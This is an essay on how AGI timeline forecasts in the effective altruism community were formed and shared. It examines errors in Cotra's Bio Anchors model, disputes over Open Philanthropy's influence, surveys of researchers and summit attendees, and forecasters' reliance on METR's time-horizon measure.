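Suppose three people use a simplified version of the model, in which effective computation grows at a constant rate from 2020. Rosa thinks it has to grow by nine powers of ten before transformative AI is possible, Viktor thinks twelve and Amina thinks fifteen. Rosa and Amina disagree by a factor of a million about how much computation AI needs, but all three accept that effective computation multiplies by 3.6 each year.

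| Forecaster | Growth needed | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10⁹ | 2036 | 2029 | 7 years |
| Viktor | 10¹² | 2042 | 2032 | 10 years |
| Amina | 10¹⁵ | 2047 | 2035 | 12 years |

Their three dates are only partly separate judgements, though an outsider might miss this because the dates are spread over eleven years. If Rosa has guessed too low and Amina too high, averaging will cancel some of the error. But it won't correct the growth rate, which makes all three expect to wait almost twice as long as they should.

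The error in algorithms does most of the damage. Correcting it alone moves Viktor's date from 2042 to 2033, while correcting only spending and hardware moves it to 2038. If Cotra had used the AlexNet figure without slowing it down, he would also have got 2038, so her caution accounts for only part of the mistake. (Her full model gives later dates than this version, because spending can't keep growing so fast for decades.)

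People who share a model are therefore independent only on the inputs they have judged for themselves. Kokotajlo says he reconsidered all of them, and he had at least worried about the one that turned out to be wrong. Someone who changed only the amount of computation needed had done real work on the question and could honestly have written "inside view" on Clarke's form, but still shared Cotra's biggest error. A better survey would ask which inputs people had changed and why.

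When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, he got a date of 2030, about the same as Kokotajlo's. Alexander finds this encouraging, because a forecaster who corrected one or two numbers would have had an excellent forecast in 2020. But the rerun is still a forecast, so the match doesn't prove that Kokotajlo was right. We can already check Cotra's assumption about algorithms, but we can't yet check her date because AGI hasn't arrived. In December 2025, Barnett still thought a median around 2050 was reasonable for economic growth of 20–30% a year, though his own median was 2045.

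### Was the model itself sound?

Critics think Alexander is too lenient about the model's flaws. He argues that its strangest comparisons hardly matter, because the very high and very low ones cancel out and the date barely changes if you keep only the most plausible one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, we have reason to doubt the one in the middle. It also argues that estimating the amount of computation was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

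The same post explains when rough estimates work. If you multiply five numbers, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of four or five. The method fails if one number has no connection with reality. It also does much worse if the errors all run in the same direction, because five factors of two multiply to 32. Alexander found that the smaller errors in Cotra's model all ran in the same direction as the big one.

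Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that Cotra's timelines were too long. He distrusted her comparisons, and expected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander agrees that the timelines were too long, but thinks this was because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* gives more credit to a new technique, letting models do more computation while answering, and argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. If so, correcting the growth rate wouldn't be enough to fix Cotra's model, because it had no input for such a change.

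In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on another problem that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, had found in Cotra's comparison of AI with the brain. She had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Her evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. But most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they couldn't show how good AI algorithms were in 2020. Alexander asked whether everyone had "just" missed this.

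At least one person had nearly noticed it two months earlier. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a defender of the model wrote that he was worried about the claim that human technology lags behind nature by about the same amount in every field. The only support he knew of was an eight-page document, and he suggested repeating the comparison for 2000 or 1950. He still relied on work descended from Bio Anchors more than on almost anything else, because he thought the alternatives were worse.

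Unlike the error in algorithmic progress, this error could go in either direction. Everyone who kept Cotra's figure expected AI too late if the algorithms of 2020 were only 30 times worse than the brain, and too early if they were 3,000 times worse. The effect may be small, because in the stripped-down model a tenfold change in the computation needed moves everyone's date by less than two years, while correcting the growth rate moves Viktor's by about ten.

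### Yudkowsky's charge against the funder

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more generally, of letting bad timelines control their funding and of publicly promoting them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example was Cotra's median timeline of about 30 years. He recalled that the organisation's leaders who disagreed with it generally expected AI even later. He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that her report represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should expect grant decisions based on views like hers.

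Yudkowsky said he was an outsider and asked insiders to correct him, but private disagreement among staff and forum posts by mid-level employees would not change his mind. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or whether the funder had put its reputation behind such a view. He was also unimpressed by public statements that gave AGI a 10% chance by 2036. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance it will sink within a week.

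The charge combines claims about what the funder believed, what it funded and what community members came to believe. Each needs different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

### What the funder believed

Rohin Shah appears to have written one detailed reply. The writer had worked at CHAI, an AI safety centre in Berkeley that Open Philanthropy funded, and linked to his own 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, and both details fit Shah. He agreed that if you had to attribute a single view to Open Philanthropy in 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years, though he thought this left out a great deal. Open Philanthropy's report on semi-informative priors had given much later dates than Cotra's report, and Davidson's gave much earlier ones.

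Others remembered people inside the organisation expecting AI sooner. MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected it earlier than Cotra's report forecast. The commenter who remembered a confidential talk in 2018 thought such secrecy significantly affected what the funder appeared to believe. But the commenter's account is one person's memory, and the talk's two speakers may have been outside advisers rather than employees, so it is weak evidence about the whole organisation.

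Davidson published his report two months after ChatGPT came out, when short timelines had become more respectable, but this timing isn't necessarily further evidence of secrecy. Someone who helped build his model said that a working version existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT's release. The person who appears to be Shah also thought that a badly run organisation couldn't have changed its strategy and polished a long report in two months. Clarke's respondents couldn't have read the published version in any case, because it came out about three months after the survey.

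### What the funder paid for

A grantmaker doesn't have to act on its median estimate. Another reply, apparently by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, quotes a 2016 statement by Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky gave AGI a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and said this forecast was important to how highly he ranked the risks of AI. Without it, he would probably still have funded the field, but as a lower priority.

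That is consistent with a 30-year median. Cotra's own forecast had a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036, so a funder could accept her forecast and still spend most of its money preparing for AI in the 2030s. Shlegeris's impression was that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending targeted earlier arrival and higher risk than the views Yudkowsky attributed to it. Staff thought they could do more good in such cases. Karnofsky also wrote four years before Cotra's report appeared, so her median can't have been the original reason for the programme.

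Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He thought grantmakers who tell researchers that AI is probably far off, but that they would like some papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. Shlegeris thought this misdescribed the staff, and that the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early. They were partly arguing about different things. Karnofsky's statement is good evidence that the funder took early arrival seriously, but it isn't evidence of whether the grants were useful or whether MIRI would have received more from a funder with a shorter median timeline.

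Another commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered granting MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, and had chosen the lower figure partly because of the signal it would send. If so, the funder knew that people read its grants as endorsements. But the signal could have been about the quality of MIRI's research, or its poor standing among academics, rather than timelines.

Nobody in the discussion sorted the grants by the timelines they assumed, which would have been the most direct test. Sorting them wouldn't have been easy, because much technical research makes sense whether AI arrives in ten years or thirty.

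### What members came to believe

The person who appears to be Shah didn't recall Open Philanthropy promoting its timelines, and thought it had published the reports to improve the discussion. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly saw them as earnest attempts to open the funder's reasoning to challenge. Cotra's request that readers not share her graphs supports both accounts. But a report can spread without a publicity campaign, and the LessWrong page for Cotra's draft lists many later posts that link to it, including one from 2026.

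Members may have followed the funder because it had money or because they thought its staff were good at reasoning. The person who appears to be Shah agreed that there was "a lot of deference from some communities" to Open Philanthropy, but guessed that its reputation for good thinking mattered more than its ability to direct funding. He thought Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. He also said Open Philanthropy tried to limit its influence. A staff member had refused to give him their opinion because they didn't want the researchers they funded to adopt their beliefs.

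Yudkowsky thought researchers would adopt Open Philanthropy's timelines because they knew where their money came from and because the funder chose people who suited it. He suspected that even the professional forecasters it hired had told it what it wanted to hear. A reply in the discussion gives a good reason to doubt that suspicion. Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while a panel of forecasters with strong records, asked in 2022, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. If the forecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted much faster progress. Yudkowsky answered that funders like criticism that pushes them further in the direction they already lean, which for Open Philanthropy meant later dates. That could explain the forecasters' answers, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he could treat both agreement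 and disagreement with the funder as signs of its influence.

Money and reputation are also hard to separate. Open Philanthropy could pay people to spend a year or more on a report and then send it to experts for review, which few independent writers could do. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* complains that 169 pages of equations and graphs impress people more than a correct argument in a less impressive form. If so, members could have deferred to Cotra purely because her work looked so thorough, and the funder's money would still have paid for that thoroughness.

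It is also unclear whether the funder made members expect AI later. One commenter recalled that many effective altruists had even longer timelines in 2020, and that Cotra's report argued against giving much probability to dates after 2100. If her report moved people from 2080 to 2050, Open Philanthropy led them to expect AI sooner. Yudkowsky's complaint fits people who would otherwise have listened to him, but nobody knows how many there were.

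Clarke's survey provides only indirect evidence of what members came to believe, and none of what Open Philanthropy's staff believed or which grants they made. The Open Philanthropy cluster's lead makes it likely that people associated with the funder had a large influence on the respondents, or at least that respondents thought so. But the survey doesn't show that members held a 30-year median, because no respondent gave a date.

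The results suggest that people would rely on forecasters who had no large grants budget. Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Christiano were among the most popular answers, and none of them controlled nearly as much money as Open Philanthropy. Cotra's large lead over them could reflect her employer's money, the quality of her report or the lack of anything else as detailed. A survey could begin to separate these explanations by asking respondents whether they had received or hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy. If those who had done neither named Cotra just as often, it would be hard to argue that money was the main reason.

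## How closely members agree and whether they know it

Clarke's survey collected names but no dates, so it can't show how closely forum users agreed about when AGI would arrive. Later surveys asked about timing, and one also asked people what they thought their colleagues believed. Close agreement is hard to interpret because people could have seen the same evidence or relied on the same few forecasters, or those who disagreed could have gone to work on something else.

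### What researchers thought their colleagues expected

The best evidence on whether people know what their colleagues think comes from *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 250 people active in effective altruism and about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on the EA Forum or LessWrong. It reported a result about AGI timing only for the alignment researchers.

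*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey in which researchers rated a series of statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Later they rated the same statements according to what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. One statement was that AGI would arrive within five years, by spring 2029. Most researchers didn't expect that, but they tended to say that the community did.

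The write-up shows the split only as a chart, though the company put the anonymised answers online in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. "Didn't expect" may include people who chose the middle of the scale. A researcher who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2029 could have disagreed with the statement and still been planning for that possibility.

The result shows the direction of people's error but not its size. If the typical researcher's median was 2031 and everyone thought it was 2028, they would be off by only three years, but the two dates fall on opposite sides of the five-year cutoff. An error that small is plausible, since *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* mentions a 2023 LessWrong survey with a median of 2030 for AGI.

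Respondents' own views and their guesses about the community's views don't measure quite the same thing. If half the researchers strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, a perfectly informed person might choose the middle option to describe the community. The guesses should therefore vary less than the views, even if nobody is mistaken. AE Studio suggests asking people to predict the whole distribution next time. But this difference in spread doesn't explain why the guesses leaned towards "agree" when the views leaned towards "disagree".

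Berg and colleagues compare their results to the false-consensus effect, which usually means overestimating how many people share your view. Many of the researchers surveyed seem to have made the opposite mistake, thinking their view was unusual when it was common. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

### Why a misread consensus matters

Suppose a hundred researchers each privately think there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, but mistakenly believe that a typical colleague would say 60%. If they all move halfway to the supposed consensus, they will all end up at 45%. A newcomer who asks around will then hear 45% from everyone, even though each researcher's own reading of the evidence supports only 30%.

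Relying on a rumoured consensus is worse in one respect than relying too heavily on Cotra's report, because there is no document to check. People can correct the rumour only by asking each other what they think.

The result is also mild evidence against the simplest kind of deference. Researchers who had adopted what they took to be the community's view would have given the same answer to both questions, and many evidently didn't. They could still have been deferring to one person, though. Someone who used Cotra's date of 2040 would have disagreed that AGI was coming by 2029, even if everyone around them seemed to expect it sooner. We also don't know whether people answered with their independent impressions or their all-things-considered views. If they had already moved their answers towards the consensus they imagined, their independent impressions were even further from it.

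The other survey offers a possible explanation for the mistake. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but expected the community to put AI risk first. On a five-point scale, they gave AI and other existential risks an average of 3.84 and guessed that the community would give 4.43. AE Studio noticed that the causes with the most funding matched the guesses better than they matched the actual ratings, and suggested that people had mistaken the priorities of funders such as Open Philanthropy for the community's.

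Something similar could happen with AGI timelines, though nobody has tested this. People who expect AGI within a few years have more reason to write about it, so readers who judge the field by its posts would overestimate how many people expect it that soon.

### Was the sample at fault?

If the 125 respondents expected AGI later than other alignment researchers did, their guesses about the field could have been right. The survey can't show whether the community misjudges its own views or the sample was unrepresentative.

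A larger survey of effective altruists poses a serious problem for AE Studio's. A critic, apparently from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cited it in the EA Forum comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Its respondents included more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations and 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority, much as AE Studio's respondents had guessed the community would. AE Studio replied that it had asked how "promising" each cause was, while the larger survey asked how resources should be divided. That difference may explain some of the conflict, but the larger sample deserves more weight, and it suggests that effective altruists know their own priorities better than AE Studio's headline implied.

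The sample of researchers also has weaknesses. One respondent wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. They had heard about the survey on the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money, and filled it in largely because the company would donate $40 to a charity of their choice. Of the 93 people who directed a donation, 37 chose AI Safety Camp. The same respondent found that about 55% of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't.

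The company answered that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. About 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and 18% helped to lead an organisation. The company also said that its main results held under stricter filters. So newcomers alone probably didn't produce the AGI result. But filtering the responses can't show how busy senior researchers who didn't take part would have answered, and one person who quit the survey halfway through suspected that there were many of them.

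Some respondents themselves worried about the field's independence. In written comments, which the company summarised with a language model, they described the community as small, insular and overly influenced by a few thought leaders.

### Fifty-nine leaders and a five-year range

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey about AGI and its risks. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small event for leaders who work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. They asked attendees to judge when this would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it.

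Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, and the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036. Thirteen people (22%) named 2030 or earlier, 30 (51%) named a year from 2031 to 2035, and 16 (27%) named a later year.

A reader contrasted this with Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence, in which his 10% and 90% years were 168 years apart. Another reader pointed out that the 168 years measure one person's uncertainty, while the summit's five years measure how far apart different people's medians were. All 59 attendees could have answered 2033 and still given AGI a substantial chance of arriving after 2100. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether they were overconfident, which was Clarke's main worry. The only other year the organisers asked for was the one by which AGI had a 25% chance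 of arriving, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030.

The same people disagreed much more about how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and the middle half between 14% and 50%. We would expect closer agreement if they had copied all their beliefs about AI from one another, so this is some evidence that they didn't. But they could have copied only the dates, since people can find many more published forecasts of AGI than of extinction.

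### The dispute over who was invited

A critic whom others addressed as Jan, apparently the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, said the survey's organisers had created an echo chamber. Jan said they had invited people partly for sharing the views of one cluster, centred on effective altruism and two of its office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. They had then given these people memos by some of the cluster's most central members, polled the attendees, and presented the results as what leaders in the field thought. Jan guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

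The organiser agreed that the effect Jan described was real but thought it was smaller than he implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the early picks did poorly. Many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, though the organiser didn't have complete data. The organiser had the impression that attendees held a wide range of views.

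Jan's complaint about memos mattered more for priorities than for timelines. The memos Jan had in mind argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. Someone could read such a memo without changing when they expect AGI. Jan's complaint about invitations could also apply to timelines, if people in the cluster expected AGI at about the same time.

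Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were "decently" represented. Inviting more people from MIRI might not have widened the range of dates much, since Bensinger said in 2022 that MIRI's timelines were "super close" to Cotra's. Inviting more academics might have widened it more.

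titotal raised a problem that no invitation list could solve, and that resembles Emrik's point about who enters the field: people who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety. Even a summit of every AI safety leader in the world would lean towards early dates. Among the 59, those who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more danger, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Inviting people because they were worried about AI would therefore have favoured early dates only slightly.

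### A wider range among AI researchers

AI researchers in general disagree far more than the summit's attendees did. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. As in 2016, the two questions produced very different dates. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

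Those two dates come from averaging many curves, which hides how much individual forecasts differed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers. The table uses the answers from researchers who, like the summit's attendees, said when the chance would reach 50%.

| Group | What AI must be able to do | Median | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
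| Summit attendees, 2026 | More than 90% of roles | 2033 | 2031–2036 (middle 50%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2043 | 2030–2073 (middle 70%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2093 | 2043–2223 (middle 70%) |

The summit's full range, from 2027 to 2045, is less than half as wide as the range for the middle 70% of researchers asked about tasks. But several things besides closer agreement could have contributed to the difference.

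The definitions differ, and the last few jobs may be by far the hardest to automate, so two people could agree on when AI will be able to do 90% of jobs but disagree by a century about the rest. The summit's attendees also answered more than two years later, after seeing more of what AI could do.

People who expect a shorter wait also have less room to disagree. At the summit, the quarter of attendees who expected AGI soonest thought it was at most five years away, and the quarter who expected it latest thought it was at least ten. If we fit a lognormal (a standard skewed curve) to the researchers' answers about tasks, the same two points fall at about 10 and 38 years. The researchers' range is more than five times as wide as the attendees' in years, but less than twice as wide if we compare the ratios of the later point to the earlier one (3.6 against 2).

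Some of the disagreement among researchers probably arises because they haven't thought much about the question. Those asked for a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for each year put it 34 years away. If the wording of a question can double the answer, a wide range of answers is poor evidence of careful independent thought. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of the two reflects hardly anyone's view.

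Readers also cannot judge agreement from the narrow band around the average curve in the published chart. In the 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain that the band was narrower than in 2022 because they surveyed more people, not because the forecasts converged.

The AI researchers did seem to know that they disagreed. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on when machines would be able to do every task. 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". Even those who said "not much" may have disagreed widely with each other. If they were the 44% closest to the median, the fitted curve implies that they expected waits of 12 to 35 years.

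### How selection alone could produce the agreement

The researchers' answers allow a rough test of titotal's point. On the same fitted curve, the 30% of researchers who expected the shortest waits answered less than about 12 years. Selecting them involves no discussion or changes of mind. Their median wait is about seven years, and the middle half expect to wait between five and ten. The summit's attendees had a median of seven years and the same middle range.

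The match is so close because 30% is a convenient cutoff. Nobody chose the attendees for their timelines, some of them expected to wait well over 12 years, and many AI researchers have probably changed their forecasts since 2023. But the exercise shows that a group can agree as closely as the summit's attendees did without any deference.

Copying could have produced the same result, since a ten-year range of forecasts shrinks to five years if everyone moves halfway to the group's average. Evidence could have too, since the range might shrink as much if everyone studied the same measurements of AI progress and drew sensible conclusions from them.

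Asking people outside the community is one way to look for shared evidence. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years. Few of them probably got their dates from friends in effective altruism, so this is some evidence that short timelines are not peculiar to one social circle. However, they may have read some of the same reports or heard the same predictions from the heads of AI companies.

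### Votes and reasons on the forum

The EA Forum's polls cover a more ordinary group of members. In late 2025, *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts now do. Voters chose from 21 positions between 2026 and "never". The median was 2035, and about 15% chose 2030 or earlier, compared with 22% at the summit. The real gap may be larger, because the forum's question left out physical work, and several summit attendees said they would have given earlier dates for jobs done on a computer.

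The pollster suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote, and that effective altruists as a whole expected AGI later than the voters did. They gave no vote count, though another of their polls in the series drew 39 votes. One commenter argued that nobody could name a median year better than a random number generator, and ran one twice, getting 2158 and 2083.

In an earlier poll, in April 2025, Tremlett (*Three polls*, 2025) asked forum users to mark their view of the claim that AGI by 2028 was more likely than not, on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Sixty-four did, but it isn't clear what their positions meant. One voter, who put the chance at about 40%, wondered whether to choose full disagreement, because 40% is less than half, or stay near the middle, because it is close to half. The voter chose weak disagreement.

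The same voter had not read the definition. Tremlett had borrowed it from a Metaculus question that required an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, two academic tests and an old Atari game. Several voters thought these criteria were very easy to meet, and one wouldn't have been surprised if AI had already met them. When someone pointed this out to the voter who had said 40%, they agreed that 50% or more was fair under those criteria. Two people who agreed about AI could therefore place themselves far apart on the line because they had different definitions in mind.

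The voting was also public. Each voter's initials appeared on the line, so people could see where others stood before voting. One person moved from 78% disagreement to 33%, but didn't say why. The Zurich students' answers converged when they could see each other's, and the same may have happened here. Public voting might also have made people reluctant to stand alone at one end. *Community Polls for the Community*, which put questions from a survey of effective altruism's leaders to ordinary members, asked readers to vote before looking at the leaders' answers "to avoid anchoring". Tremlett could have learned more about the effect of public voting by hiding the votes from half the users and comparing the two groups.

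The comments are more informative than the positions. One voter gave a 20% chance based on a model they had built, which is an independent impression. Another expected AGI around 2030 because of their own analysis "as well as a lot of other analysis" they had seen, which is a mixture of independent judgment and deference. A third wrote only "Ai 2027", the name of the scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published that month. This looks like deference, although the voter may have studied the scenario closely and found it convincing.

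A range of dates shows that members aren't all repeating the same year, but not whether they worked out their dates separately. Rosa, Viktor and Amina shared one mistake even though their dates were further apart than those of the middle half of the summit's attendees.

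## Whether forecasts since 2022 followed evidence or people

If forum users changed their AGI dates mainly because a few respected people changed theirs, they should have done so soon after those people announced new forecasts, and their dates should have moved closer to those forecasts. If they were responding to evidence about AI, people with no ties to effective altruism should have moved their dates in the same direction at about the same time. The four years after Clarke's survey are a fair test because AI improved quickly and several forecasters left a public record.

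### Four years of changing dates

The fullest record is *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018, with their reasons where they could remember them. The figures for November 2023 come from *AI Timelines*, a LessWrong dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil.

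| Date | Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2029 |
| July 2022 | Lifland | AGI | 2050 |
| Summer 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About 2060 |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
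| November 2023 | Cotra | 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027 |
| January 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2038 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Start of 2035 |

For Kokotajlo and Lifland, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of their early entries are approximate because they were answering slightly different questions. Cotra's two dates are for different targets, so the four years between them don't measure how much she changed her mind.

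The Metaculus median was 2039 in Epoch AI's January 2023 review. Metaculus isn't much help in determining whether forecasts followed evidence or people, because its users may read the same posts as forum members.

### Researchers moved about as far as Lifland

OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys led by Katja Grace. From one survey to the next, AI researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Over roughly the same period, Lifland's median moved 12 years earlier, from 2050 to 2038.

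This is the best evidence that the community was responding to AI itself. Few of the thousands of researchers could have got their dates from the EA Forum, and their combined forecast was still about nine years later than Lifland's, so they hadn't simply adopted his view. But they had heard many public predictions, including some from the heads of AI companies.

Erdil, the sceptic in the 2023 dialogue, gave a median of 40 years for the automation of 99% of remote jobs, or about 2063. By 2026, when Ord used him as an example of long timelines, his median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. That was about 18 years sooner than his 2023 forecast, though he still disagreed with Kokotajlo.

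Lifland attributes his changes to both evidence and people. In July 2022, he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He thinks his later move to 2038 was probably due to faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps to "further digesting Ajeya's update". In mid-2024 he moved to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views because those who go into AI safety tend to expect AI soon.

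Kokotajlo's median was only a year earlier in April 2025 than in July 2022, while Lifland's had moved 19 years towards it. We would expect this if Kokotajlo had influenced Lifland, but also if Kokotajlo had been closer to right and Lifland had followed the evidence as it came in. They were writing *AI 2027* together for the last part of that period, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

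Even the exact date of a change doesn't always show whether a forecaster followed evidence or other people. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2050 in early 2020 to around 2030 that November. Cotra had posted her draft in September, and OpenAI had released GPT-3 a few months before that.

### Cotra defers to Greenblatt

By 7 January 2025, Cotra had posted a comment on the 2023 dialogue saying that her timelines had become much shorter and were now similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. She now chose to "defer heavily to Ryan and people in his reference class", meaning engineers at METR and Redwood. She said they understood the arguments she considered most important as well as she did, and had far more experience with the newest AI systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her work.

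She didn't trust people at AI companies in the same way. They had the most hands-on experience, but she found them less rigorous about the arguments, and some had wrongly predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025.

Cotra also had evidence of her own. At Open Philanthropy she had funded new tests of whether AI could carry out long, realistic tasks. She had expected AI to take two to three years to master them, but it was on course to take one to one and a half. Yet AI agents were still useless to her personally, and she was unsure whether that meant progress in the real world would be slower than the tests implied. On that question she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that it didn't matter much, although her own intuitions were closer to those of a more sceptical commenter. In the forum's terms, her all-things-considered view had moved further than her independent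 impression.

Anyone who had relied on Cotra since 2022 was now relying partly on Greenblatt, whether or not they had heard of him. That may have improved their forecast, since Cotra had studied the question for years and was probably better than most of her readers at choosing whom to trust. But her forecast was not a fully independent check on Greenblatt's, because it relied partly on his judgment.

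The effect on an average can be large. Suppose a reader weights Cotra, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo equally, and Greenblatt's opinion makes up 70% of Cotra's forecast and 30% of Kokotajlo's. Greenblatt's opinion then makes up two-thirds of the reader's average instead of one-third. These percentages are invented, since neither Cotra nor Kokotajlo has published any, but both have said they defer to Greenblatt on some things.

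Cotra also adopted one of Greenblatt's definitions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, apparently recorded in late 2025, she said that "top-human-expert-dominating AI" would probably arrive in the early 2030s. Greenblatt uses this term for AI that is better than any human expert at every task people can do remotely from a computer. Sharing a definition makes forecasts easier to compare and doesn't by itself make them less independent.

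These forecasters also read each other's drafts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for comments or discussion. This probably improved the forecast, but it also gave four people whom members might treat as separate sources a chance to pick up each other's views before publication.

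### How METR's time horizon became a shared input

METR's time horizon estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first published the measure in March 2025. It works like this:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to do them.
2. Have an AI model attempt each task several times.
3. Fit a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people.
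4. Find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model may need only a few minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to be more reliable.

Forecasters like the measure because it has grown fairly steadily. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave its doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Going from a five-hour horizon to 2,000 hours (roughly a working year) takes between eight and nine doublings, which is about five years at the historical rate and just over three at the 2025 rate.

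Greenblatt used the trend again in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He cited METR's measurements, new models that had exceeded his expectations, and his own experiments, in which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful software work with little help. The experiments gave him evidence beyond METR's graph.

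The AI Futures Project relied on the graph even more directly. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* called the graph the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The group was predicting when an AI company would have an "automated coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

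In a rough calculation starting from a one-hour horizon, his old values for those two numbers give a wait of nearly six years, and his new ones give less than four. Most of the difference comes from the change in doubling time. His full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development, and its median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

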